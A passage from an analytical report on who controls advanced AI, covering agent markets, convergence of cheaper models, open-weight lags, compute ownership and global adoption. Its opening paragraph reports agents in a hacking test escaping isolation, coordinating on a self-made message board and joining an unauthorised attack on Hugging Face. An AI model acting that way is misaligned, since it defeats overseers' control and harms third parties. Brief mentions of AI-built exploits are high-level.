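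OpenAI's researchers have had similar trouble. Noam Brown said in a September 2026 interview that coordination among agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, and that the rest came from single agents working for longer. In training, groups of agents easily end up working independently.

However, an incident in July 2026 is evidence that AI can coordinate on a large scale. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues list this among the failures because the agents held false beliefs about how the test was scored and did not simply do their assigned tasks. It was a failure of control, but the 700 agents, which all belonged to one company, also worked together without instructions to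 do so.

### A market of weak agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tried to coordinate agents without a coordinator by putting them in a market. At each step of a task, each agent that judges itself relevant bids for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collects the reward if the task succeeds.

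Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a checker bids 6, and a correct answer is worth 10. The planner pays 2 to the house, the executor pays 5 to the planner, and the checker pays 6 to the executor and collects the 10. The planner makes a profit of 3, the executor 1 and the checker 4. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 6. Agents that keep losing money go bankrupt and new ones replace them, while the system makes modified copies of the rich ones. Agents that take useful early steps earn money because later agents will pay for the position those steps create.

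Qi and colleagues deliberately limited each agent. On a test of financial questions, for instance, each had only one of the four tools. After 30 training tasks, the market answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four tools. The market also did better on scientific research questions and two engineering problems, in one case cutting the average cost of moving data by 28% compared with a rival method.

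The gains are less certain than the headline figures suggest. On a mathematics test, the market improved from 15.9% to 57.0%, ahead of the 51.9% officially reported for the same model working alone. But 57.0% was the market's best run, and its average was 43.9%, below the single agent's score. On the financial questions, the single agent had no comparable training, so part of the market's lead may come from practice. A rival method that also improved with experience, and gave its agents all the tools, scored 50%. A group of limited agents can therefore beat a single agent with all the tools, but it doesn't do so reliably.

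### Many agents, few owners

The agents in this market bought, sold and went bankrupt separately, but on each test they all ran on the same model, whose weights did not change. Only their instructions, bids and wealth differed. For the scientific questions, the model was Gemini 3 Flash, whose weights Google keeps private, so Google could have shut down the whole market by withdrawing it. The mathematics test used Llama or Gemma, whose weights are openly available, so their developers could not have shut down the market this way. Adding more agents would not have changed this in either case.

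| | One owner | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | A company runs thousands of copies of its own model | Firms each run their own copy of an open-weight model |
| Different models | A company sends each request to one of its own specialised models | Independent developers' agents trade with one another |

Many separate firms can also rent the same private model, but its owner keeps control of it. Imas and colleagues cite a finding that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age. AI may therefore make it easier to start a firm with few employees, but a firm that rents its AI depends more on a supplier.

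Groups of copies avoid much of the friction in human organisations because copies share the same weights, can pass on their complete working state and can pursue the same objective. This advantage could favour a single owner. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect agents built on one base model to conflict less with one another. If any group of AI agents passes the threshold for a giant firm, it will probably be a group of copies.

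Copies also share weaknesses. Suppose three agents each get 10% of questions wrong and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they are copies that fail on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Drexler's proposal to have AI systems check one another relies on such independence. A group of different models would have better checks and more complementary skills, though a group of copies would coordinate more easily. But one company can train several different models, so even a mixed group can have a single owner.

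The number of AI agents could grow enormously without any increase in the number of owners. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if efficiency gains and investment together keep increasing effective computing power tenfold each year, in a decade there could be about ten billion AI instances for each one today, which is more than the number of people. Control over them would depend on who owned the models and chips.

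Control can also come from running the network. Whoever operates the router decides which agents get work, so an open protocol lets a newcomer connect but doesn't guarantee it any work. Tomašev and colleagues want markets of AI agents to be insulated from the open internet. Outside data would come only through vetted gateways, and humans would carry out checks before agents affect the real world. These precautions are sensible, but they would give the gateway's operator power over who may trade, whether that operator was a public body, a group of firms or a single company.

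## Do cheaper models catch up with the best ones?

A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on a supplier, but this is worth little if private models are far better. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper from MIT FutureTech, argues that "meek" models, those trained or run on a small fixed budget, will approach the best ones even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially.

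In slides with the same title, Thompson explains why this matters. If only large models have advanced abilities, a few companies or countries will dominate, and developing countries will fall far behind. If small models have them too, both developing countries and cybercriminals will get better tools.

### Why the gap should shrink

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula that other researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

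L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

- L is the loss.
- C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations.
- 1.7 is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can be sure whether "I'd like a cup of" will continue with "tea" or "coffee".

The rest of the loss is avoidable, but it falls slowly as compute grows. The exponent is 0.155, so halving this part of the loss takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

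Suppose that two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Every year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the gap between their losses is

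gap = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

where A is 1070, α is 0.155 and C₀ is the 10^20 operations they both started with. The 1.7 cancels out. With these numbers, the formula simplifies to 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t). The meek developer removes 19% of its avoidable loss each year and the leader removes 34%, but the leader soon has little left to remove.

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss | Leading model's loss | Gap |
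|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks when both losses are falling at the same speed. If we write g_h for hardware growth, g_alg for algorithmic growth and g_i for growth in spending, this happens at

t = ln( ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_alg) ) / (α × ln g_i)

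which is ln(2.64 / 1.37) / (0.155 × 1.27), or about 3.3 years. Murray, in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years, but the paper's own values give 3.3. The starting budget doesn't appear in the formula, so the peak comes 3.3 years after a developer at the frontier stops increasing its budget, whatever that budget was. The exponent matters a lot more. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

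No one could spend the $113 trillion in the last row of the table, which is about what the whole world economy produces in a year. This hardly affects the argument. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changes little if the leader's spending stops growing after five years, because by then extra compute barely improves the leader's predictions.

Most people run models rather than train them, and they should catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they had. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford a model ten times as large. Developers who train efficiently increase the data in proportion to the model's size, so that larger model has had 100 times as much training compute. At the assumed rate, users can soon afford the frontier model itself, which closes the gap if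 somebody offers it to them.

The data available in 2025 gave some evidence that people with little money could use nearly the best AI, but hardly any that they could build it. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, the best models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models at any price. Gundlach and colleagues had no figures for training budgets, so they used model size as a rough substitute, and small models seemed to be keeping a constant distance from the best ones or falling further behind.

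### What a small gap in loss can hide

By this model, $1,000 was a leading budget in 2017, so the gap between a $1,000 model and the frontier should have peaked around 2020. But no one has yet shown that $1,000 of training from scratch can produce a model that does anything like the work of a frontier model. Evidently, a small difference in average loss can come with a large difference in ability.

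Arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and one model gives the right answer a probability of 90% while another gives it 1%. Their losses on those tokens differ by ln(90) = 4.5, but averaged over all the text the difference is only 0.0045, less than half the gap in the last row of the table. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give elementary mathematics as an example.

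They also calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is 2.65 divided by the gap, which is about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. The models become harder to tell apart, but even after twenty years an ideal observer would need only a long paragraph.

A more serious limitation is that the argument assumes models imitate a fixed body of human text. There is a limit to how well any model can predict that text, so the leading model eventually has little left to improve. But in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers now rely on heavily, a model may acquire skills that no human text contains. Developers also train models on synthetic data generated by other models, and they can make this data harder and harder. Gundlach and colleagues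 say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds in these cases.

They make another exception for contests. A competitor can win by seeking out the situations its opponent handles badly, so even a small average difference may decide the result. In some games, a player whose compute grows exponentially might keep pulling further ahead, at least until both approach perfect play.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

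In a sequel from the same group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether the gap closes depends on how we measure ability. They write P(C) for a model's performance with effective training compute C, and assume that P is smooth and never falls as C grows. The meek developer has a^t × C₀ after t years and the leader has b^t × C₀, where b is greater than a and both are greater than 1. If

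P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

approaches zero over time for every choice of a, b and C₀, they call the measure meek. Otherwise they call it mighty.

Every bounded measure is meek. A score that never falls and can't exceed a ceiling must eventually level off. Both developers are moving along the same curve, so their scores level off at the same value, though the leader gets there sooner.

An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, meaning that P(C) / ln(ln C) approaches zero as C grows. (The proof also assumes that P's growth is eventually regular.) The logarithms of the two developers' compute are roughly t × ln a and t × ln b, so the gap between them still grows. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant gap of ln(ln b / ln a), which is 0.66 for the growth rates above. If a measure grows more slowly than ln(ln C), the gap between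 the two developers closes.

| How the measure grows with compute | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling, like a percentage score | Shrinks to zero |
| √(ln ln C) | Shrinks to zero, although there is no ceiling |
| ln ln C | Settles at a constant |
| ln C | Grows by the same amount every year |
| C^0.155 | Grows exponentially |

Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. Such a slowdown would delay convergence but not change which gaps eventually close.

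The same ability often has both a bounded and an unbounded measure. Suppose that a job consists of many steps, and that one model gets 99% of them right and another gets 99.9%. Their accuracy differs by only 0.9 percentage points, but the first model makes a mistake every 100 steps on average and the second every 1,000. If mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the job, a model with an error rate of ε can complete a job of

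n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε)

steps with probability q. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps for the first model and 693 for the second. On a job of 1,000 steps, the second model succeeds 37% of the time and the first about once in 23,000 attempts.

We can apply this to the two developers with the $1,000 budgets. Error rates fall roughly in proportion to avoidable loss, so if both developers begin with 99% accuracy, the earlier growth rates give:

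| Year | Meek model's accuracy | Leader's accuracy | Meek model's steps per mistake | Leader's steps per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 99.65% | 99.87% | 290 | 770 |
| 10 | 99.88% | 99.98% | 830 | 6,000 |
| 20 | 99.986% | 99.9997% | 6,900 | 357,000 |

Whether the meek model is catching up depends on the measure. Between years 5 and 20, the gap in accuracy shrinks from 0.22 points to 0.014, while the gap in steps grows from about 480 to 350,000.

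Fogelson and colleagues find the same split when they extrapolate METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. They assume that the leader's limit doubles every seven months and that a meek model follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. The gap in success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour or four hours grows and then disappears, while the gap in the longest task each can complete keeps growing. They describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

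### The measure decides the forecast

The right measure depends on what someone wants to use the model for. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks her AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so she will eventually see little reason to pay for the most expensive model. The other wants to leave the AI alone for as long as possible, and for him the best model's advantage keeps growing.

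Chess has both kinds of measure too. In a standard model of contests, a player of strength x beats a player of strength y with probability x / (x + y). If the world champion has a strength of 1, a phone 999 and a supercomputer 99,999, the phone beats the champion 99.9% of the time and the supercomputer does so 99.999% of the time. Anyone who only wants to beat humans can use the phone, but the supercomputer wins 99% of its games against the phone.

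Whether cheaper models catch up can depend on how intelligence is defined. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1, so no agent's score can exceed the sum of the environments' weights. If more compute never lowers that score, cheaper models must eventually catch up on it. Epoch's Capabilities Index has no ceiling, and Fogelson and colleagues note that it seems to rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On that index, a leader whose spending kept growing exponentially would pull further ahead every year. Both are attempts to measure how capable a system is across many tasks, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether capability will spread because of the mathematics of the measures, not because of test results.

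Whether an ability has a ceiling also affects policy. Restricting a rival country's access to chips can keep it behind permanently if the ability has no ceiling, but otherwise only delays it. Some dangers have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, further improvement may add little to the harm, so cheaper models will eventually be about as dangerous as the best ones. Other dangers, such as the number of computers someone can attack or how quickly an attack adapts to the defence, have no obvious ceiling.

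Rewards can also depend only on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins even when its advantage is tiny. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework can't represent such cases, because it treats each model's performance separately. Many markets are at least partly like this, so the leader could earn most of the income even when the ability is bounded.

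### How far behind are open-weight models?

These theorems are about the long run. Convergence could take a long time, and leaders may pull ahead before it begins. For the present, the best evidence comes from open-weight models, although they aren't meek in the strict sense because their developers spend far more than $1,000 and keep increasing their budgets.

| Source | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
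|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |

The May figure of four months depends on a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model must score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks,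 possibly because their developers train more heavily for the public ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models from Chinese developers. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the stronger one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

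AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will reproduce the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

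The newer figures come from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research on the subject. They don't necessarily mean that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, can already do real damage. Epoch AI reports that the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

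The research firm SemiAnalysis reports a faster trend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The report divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. It finds that the time has roughly halved with each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era in 2024, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents.

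However, matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the current best model, and the leading developers have also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues report that these developers released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. The leading developers therefore had time for about two more releases while open-weight developers caught up with o1-preview, and for nearly three while they caught up with Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues also say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although an open-weight model, Kimi K3, may score higher on their benchmarks.

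### How followers catch up

The developers of open-weight models usually have less compute than their rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as leading Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. It examines how far developers can make up for having less compute.

The most effective way for cheaper models to catch up seems to be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can take surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling its models.

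Distillation has limits, especially when the new model is small. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a mathematics benchmark and 72% on graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 94% and 62%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. The smallest model kept most of R1's mathematics score but lost more than half of its science score, so a single benchmark can make distillation look better than it is. Copying outputs also can't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so developers trying to catch up still need to do their own.

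Followers can also copy methods that leak or appear in published papers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release, sometimes with several times less compute. But leaders can copy followers too, most easily when the followers publish their weights.

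Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in compute by a factor of several, but that all these methods together probably don't eliminate it. This fits the measured lags quite well. If the leaders' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about ten months. If copying reduces the advantage to threefold, the lead falls to about five months.

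Falling prices help people who only want to use AI. In AISI's tests, on the tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Someone satisfied with the performance of last year's best AI may therefore be able to run a comparable model at home.

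### How leaders stay ahead

The meek-models argument depends on better algorithms reaching everyone. If the leader instead made all the improvements and kept them secret, only better hardware would help the meek developer, whose effective compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.92-fold. By the same formula, the gap in loss would peak at 0.55 after almost six years, nearly three times as high as before. It would fall to half its peak about 22 years from the start, rather than nine. On bounded measures, the gap would still close eventually.

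Improvements that everyone knows about can also favour the leader. Epoch AI points out that some, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

Leaders can use their extra compute to run models as well as to train them. Running a model longer on a single task brings diminishing returns. Fogelson and colleagues note that benchmark scores and playing strength in several board games eventually level off, so a rich user gains only a limited advantage this way. But the rich user can also do more tasks. At $1,000 per attack, someone with $1 million could use GLM-5.3 to produce a thousand attacks, while someone with $1,000 could produce only one with the same model. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how such differences translate into income, which will depend on who owns the compute.

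Every measured lag also starts from a model's release, not from the end of its training. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before release. They estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos around 114 days before it released Fable, the public version. An open-weight model that arrives four months after such a release arrives nearly eight months after the closed model was ready. The developers catching up also hold their models back for a while, so the true difference is somewhat smaller. Still, before release, a leading developer can use its model for its own research, and competitors can't distil it because they have no access to it.

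The open-weight lag also depends on developers choosing to publish their weights. According to Epoch AI, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. If the few developers near the frontier all stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow by a month every month, even if their unpublished models kept up with the leaders.

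### What a fixed lag means when progress speeds up

A lag in months measures how long ago another model reached the follower's level, but not how much weaker the follower is than today's best model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index in June 2026, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model had already reached 60.

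The same lag means a larger gap in ability when AI improves faster, as with the seven-month lag of Chinese models. When a follower is four months behind, the leader can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long if task length doubles every seven months, but 16 times as long if it doubles every month. To stay equally close, followers would have to shorten their lag as fast as progress sped up. That would be difficult because even a developer who immediately understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

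When a danger begins at a fixed level of ability, the lag is the time between the first closed model that reaches that level and the first downloadable model that does. AISI regards this as time for defenders to prepare, for example by repairing the flaws that the closed model can find. If progress sped up and the lag stayed the same, defenders would have as long as before to prepare for each new ability, but they would have to prepare for more of them at once.

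## Who controls and uses advanced AI today?

Four groups have some control over advanced AI: the companies that own the chips, the developers that train frontier models, the people with copies of open-weight models, and everyone who uses AI. The first two groups have only a handful of important members, while about a billion people use AI.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Google's TPUv7, for example, can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026.

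Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip supply is also concentrated, and *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) attributes over 60% of all AI computing power to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sells most of its chips, so it doesn't control what they run, but it can influence who gets new ones first.

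These estimates come from company accounts and analysts' reports, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists what they leave out. They omit chips smuggled into China, so China's true share is higher by an unknown amount. A significant minority of the world's compute belongs to "other" owners whom Epoch AI can't identify in detail. The data also show which company owns a chip but not which country it is in, and US companies often build data centres abroad.

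There is less evidence about where AI computing power is located. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China 15%. But the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total and is less likely to include supercomputers that their builders keep quiet about.

### Who trains frontier models

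Owning chips is not the same as training frontier models. Epoch AI finds that Microsoft and Amazon own enormous numbers of chips but have less advanced AI labs than Google and Meta, and that Oracle mostly rents its chips out. Two of the leading developers own hardly any chips. The next table uses estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
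|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

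The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top few is uncertain. Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, no more than about 40% of the world total. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs the systems that select the posts and adverts people see on Google's and Meta's services.

A developer that rents its chips depends on their owner. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which sells a competing model, and more recently from SpaceX, which owns another competitor. Either could refuse to renew its contract, but it would lose a very large customer, and Anthropic has other suppliers. Supplying chips therefore gives a company less control over a model than owning the model does.

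A newcomer would find it hard to join these five developers. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, and by the end of 2025 it drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. All five developers belong to US companies, and Epoch AI's index showed that every frontier model since 2023 has also belonged to a US company.

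### Who holds open weights

No one knows how many people have copies of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can pass it on. Far fewer people can run the largest ones. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which fill a terabyte of memory at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes 13 of them, at tens of thousands of dollars each.

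Someone who has an open-weight model but lacks the hardware to run it can rent that hardware. The big cloud companies also offer open-weight models ready to use, so much "independent" AI probably runs on chips owned by the same five owners. Customers can take an open-weight model to another provider, but those who rent a closed model can switch only if its developer allows several providers to offer it.

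### Who uses AI

The most detailed figures on use by country come from Microsoft, which estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product during a given period. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the second-quarter figures in EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). "Global North" roughly means the world's richer countries. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

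| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates has hardly changed. In the latest quarter, use grew by 5.2% relative to its starting level in the South and 4.7% in the North. As with accuracy scores, whether the followers seem to be catching up depends on the measure. A share of the population can't exceed 100%, so this gap will eventually close if use keeps rising everywhere.

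The world average is close to the Global South's figure because about four-fifths of working-age people live there. Around two-thirds of AI users are therefore in the Global South, although people there are less likely to use AI than people in the Global North.

Adoption rates differ much more between individual countries than between these averages. Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* gives second-quarter rates of 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% for Singapore and 49.9% for Ireland. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

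### Electricity, internet and language

Most of the obstacles to using AI are older than AI. Microsoft combines its estimates with data from sources including the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used AI in early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

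Assuming that only people with basic digital skills use AI, 39% of people with those skills in the North used it, compared with 32% in the South. If the same share of people had these skills in the South as in the North, and 32% of them still used AI, the South's overall rate would be about 22%, which would close more than half of the gap. This is a rough calculation, because people who lack digital skills also tend to have less money and are less likely to have office jobs, and skills alone wouldn't change either.

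Language also affects how much people use AI. Twelve of the fifteen countries where use grew fastest between June 2025 and March 2026 are in Asia, with South Korea first at 43%. Microsoft thinks better Asian-language models are an important reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English on a test of general knowledge, while GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. South Koreans started using ChatGPT much more after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was far better in Korean. This timing is consistent with Microsoft's explanation, but Microsoft notes that new national policies took effect in Japan over the same period, so better language skills may explain only part of the rise. Speakers of languages with little text online may have to wait much longer for good models, because there is much less text to train them on.

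### What the figures on use leave out

Microsoft estimates AI use from data on its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that the estimates cover only selected AI websites and apps, not AI inside other software, so someone who reads an AI summary above their search results every day may not count as a user. Coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is also poor, which affects the world total because China has a large population.

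Microsoft has too little data to estimate AI use in some countries, so it assigns them their regional average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical figures for this reason. The data are therefore weakest in many of the places where people are most likely to be left behind.

Microsoft's measure also counts a person who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day. Anthropic's usage index measures intensity, though only for its own model, Claude. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so 1 means average use per working-age person. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports the June 2026 values. Australia ranked first among 121 countries at 6.40, while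 Brazil scored 0.96 and Haiti 0.14. The average working-age Australian therefore used Claude about 46 times as much as the average working-age Haitian.

Anthropic found in 2025 that use per person strongly follows a country's income, and the differences between countries aren't shrinking. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of use per person in February 2026, up from 45%. If use per person were equal in about 120 countries, any 20 would account for about 17%. Within the United States, use has been evening out, though more slowly than before. The top five states' share fell from 30% to 24% in six months, and Anthropic estimates that the states could reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years.

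One company's customers are a poor sample of all AI users. Claude isn't officially available in China, and programmers are heavily overrepresented among its users. OpenAI has far more users, around one billion worldwide according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's figure for all AI products together, 18.8% of roughly 5.3 billion working-age people, also comes to about one billion. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's users include teenagers and pensioners, and one person can have several accounts. Adding up different companies' user numbers would count many people more than once.

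Use is probably uneven within poor countries too. Anthropic finds that its users there are still mostly early adopters, who often use Claude for technical, high-value work. A country's average use can therefore rise while most of its workers gain little.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, so its newer, higher figures aren't directly comparable.

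Counting firms also gives a small shop as much weight as a large factory. Suppose a town has 99 shops with five employees each and one factory with 500. If only the factory uses AI, 1% of the town's firms are users, but the factory employs about half of the town's workers. A firm also counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or one employee has used it to write an advert.

### Restricted releases

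Even people with fast internet and plenty of money may be unable to get the best AI, because developers sometimes decide not to sell it to them. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale that autumn but reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group. These decisions concentrate access to AI separately from the cost of chips. They would do so even if computing were free, and a developer could reverse its own decision in a day.

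Both companies gave safety reasons. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them but also helps attackers exploit them, and attacking is often quicker. Suppose defenders need 30 days to repair a flaw and attackers need one day to exploit it. If both get the model on the same day, everyone who uses the software is exposed for 29 days. If the defenders get it 60 days earlier, they can finish the repair before the attackers start. The concern was realistic, since AISI had measured an unusually large jump in AI hacking ability that April. But if open-weight models keep catching up within months, a restriction like this can only delay attackers' access.

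One objection is that the head start protects people unequally. When the maker of a web browser uses a restricted model to find and repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. A hospital that wrote its own booking system gets no such help unless it is one of the selected organisations. People who are slow to install updates could end up worse off, because attackers can study a repair to learn what the flaw was. An open-weight model can now do this analysis cheaply, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

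Another objection is that a private company decides who gets access. It could favour its investors or best customers and keep out competitors, and an organisation it turns down may have no one to appeal to. The developer could reply that somebody has to choose, that it knows the model best, and that flaws would remain unfixed while a public body worked out a procedure. This is a fair defence of acting quickly, but a weak one for keeping the decision private indefinitely. Published criteria, a time limit and an outside body to hear appeals would address much of the problem without giving everyone the model.

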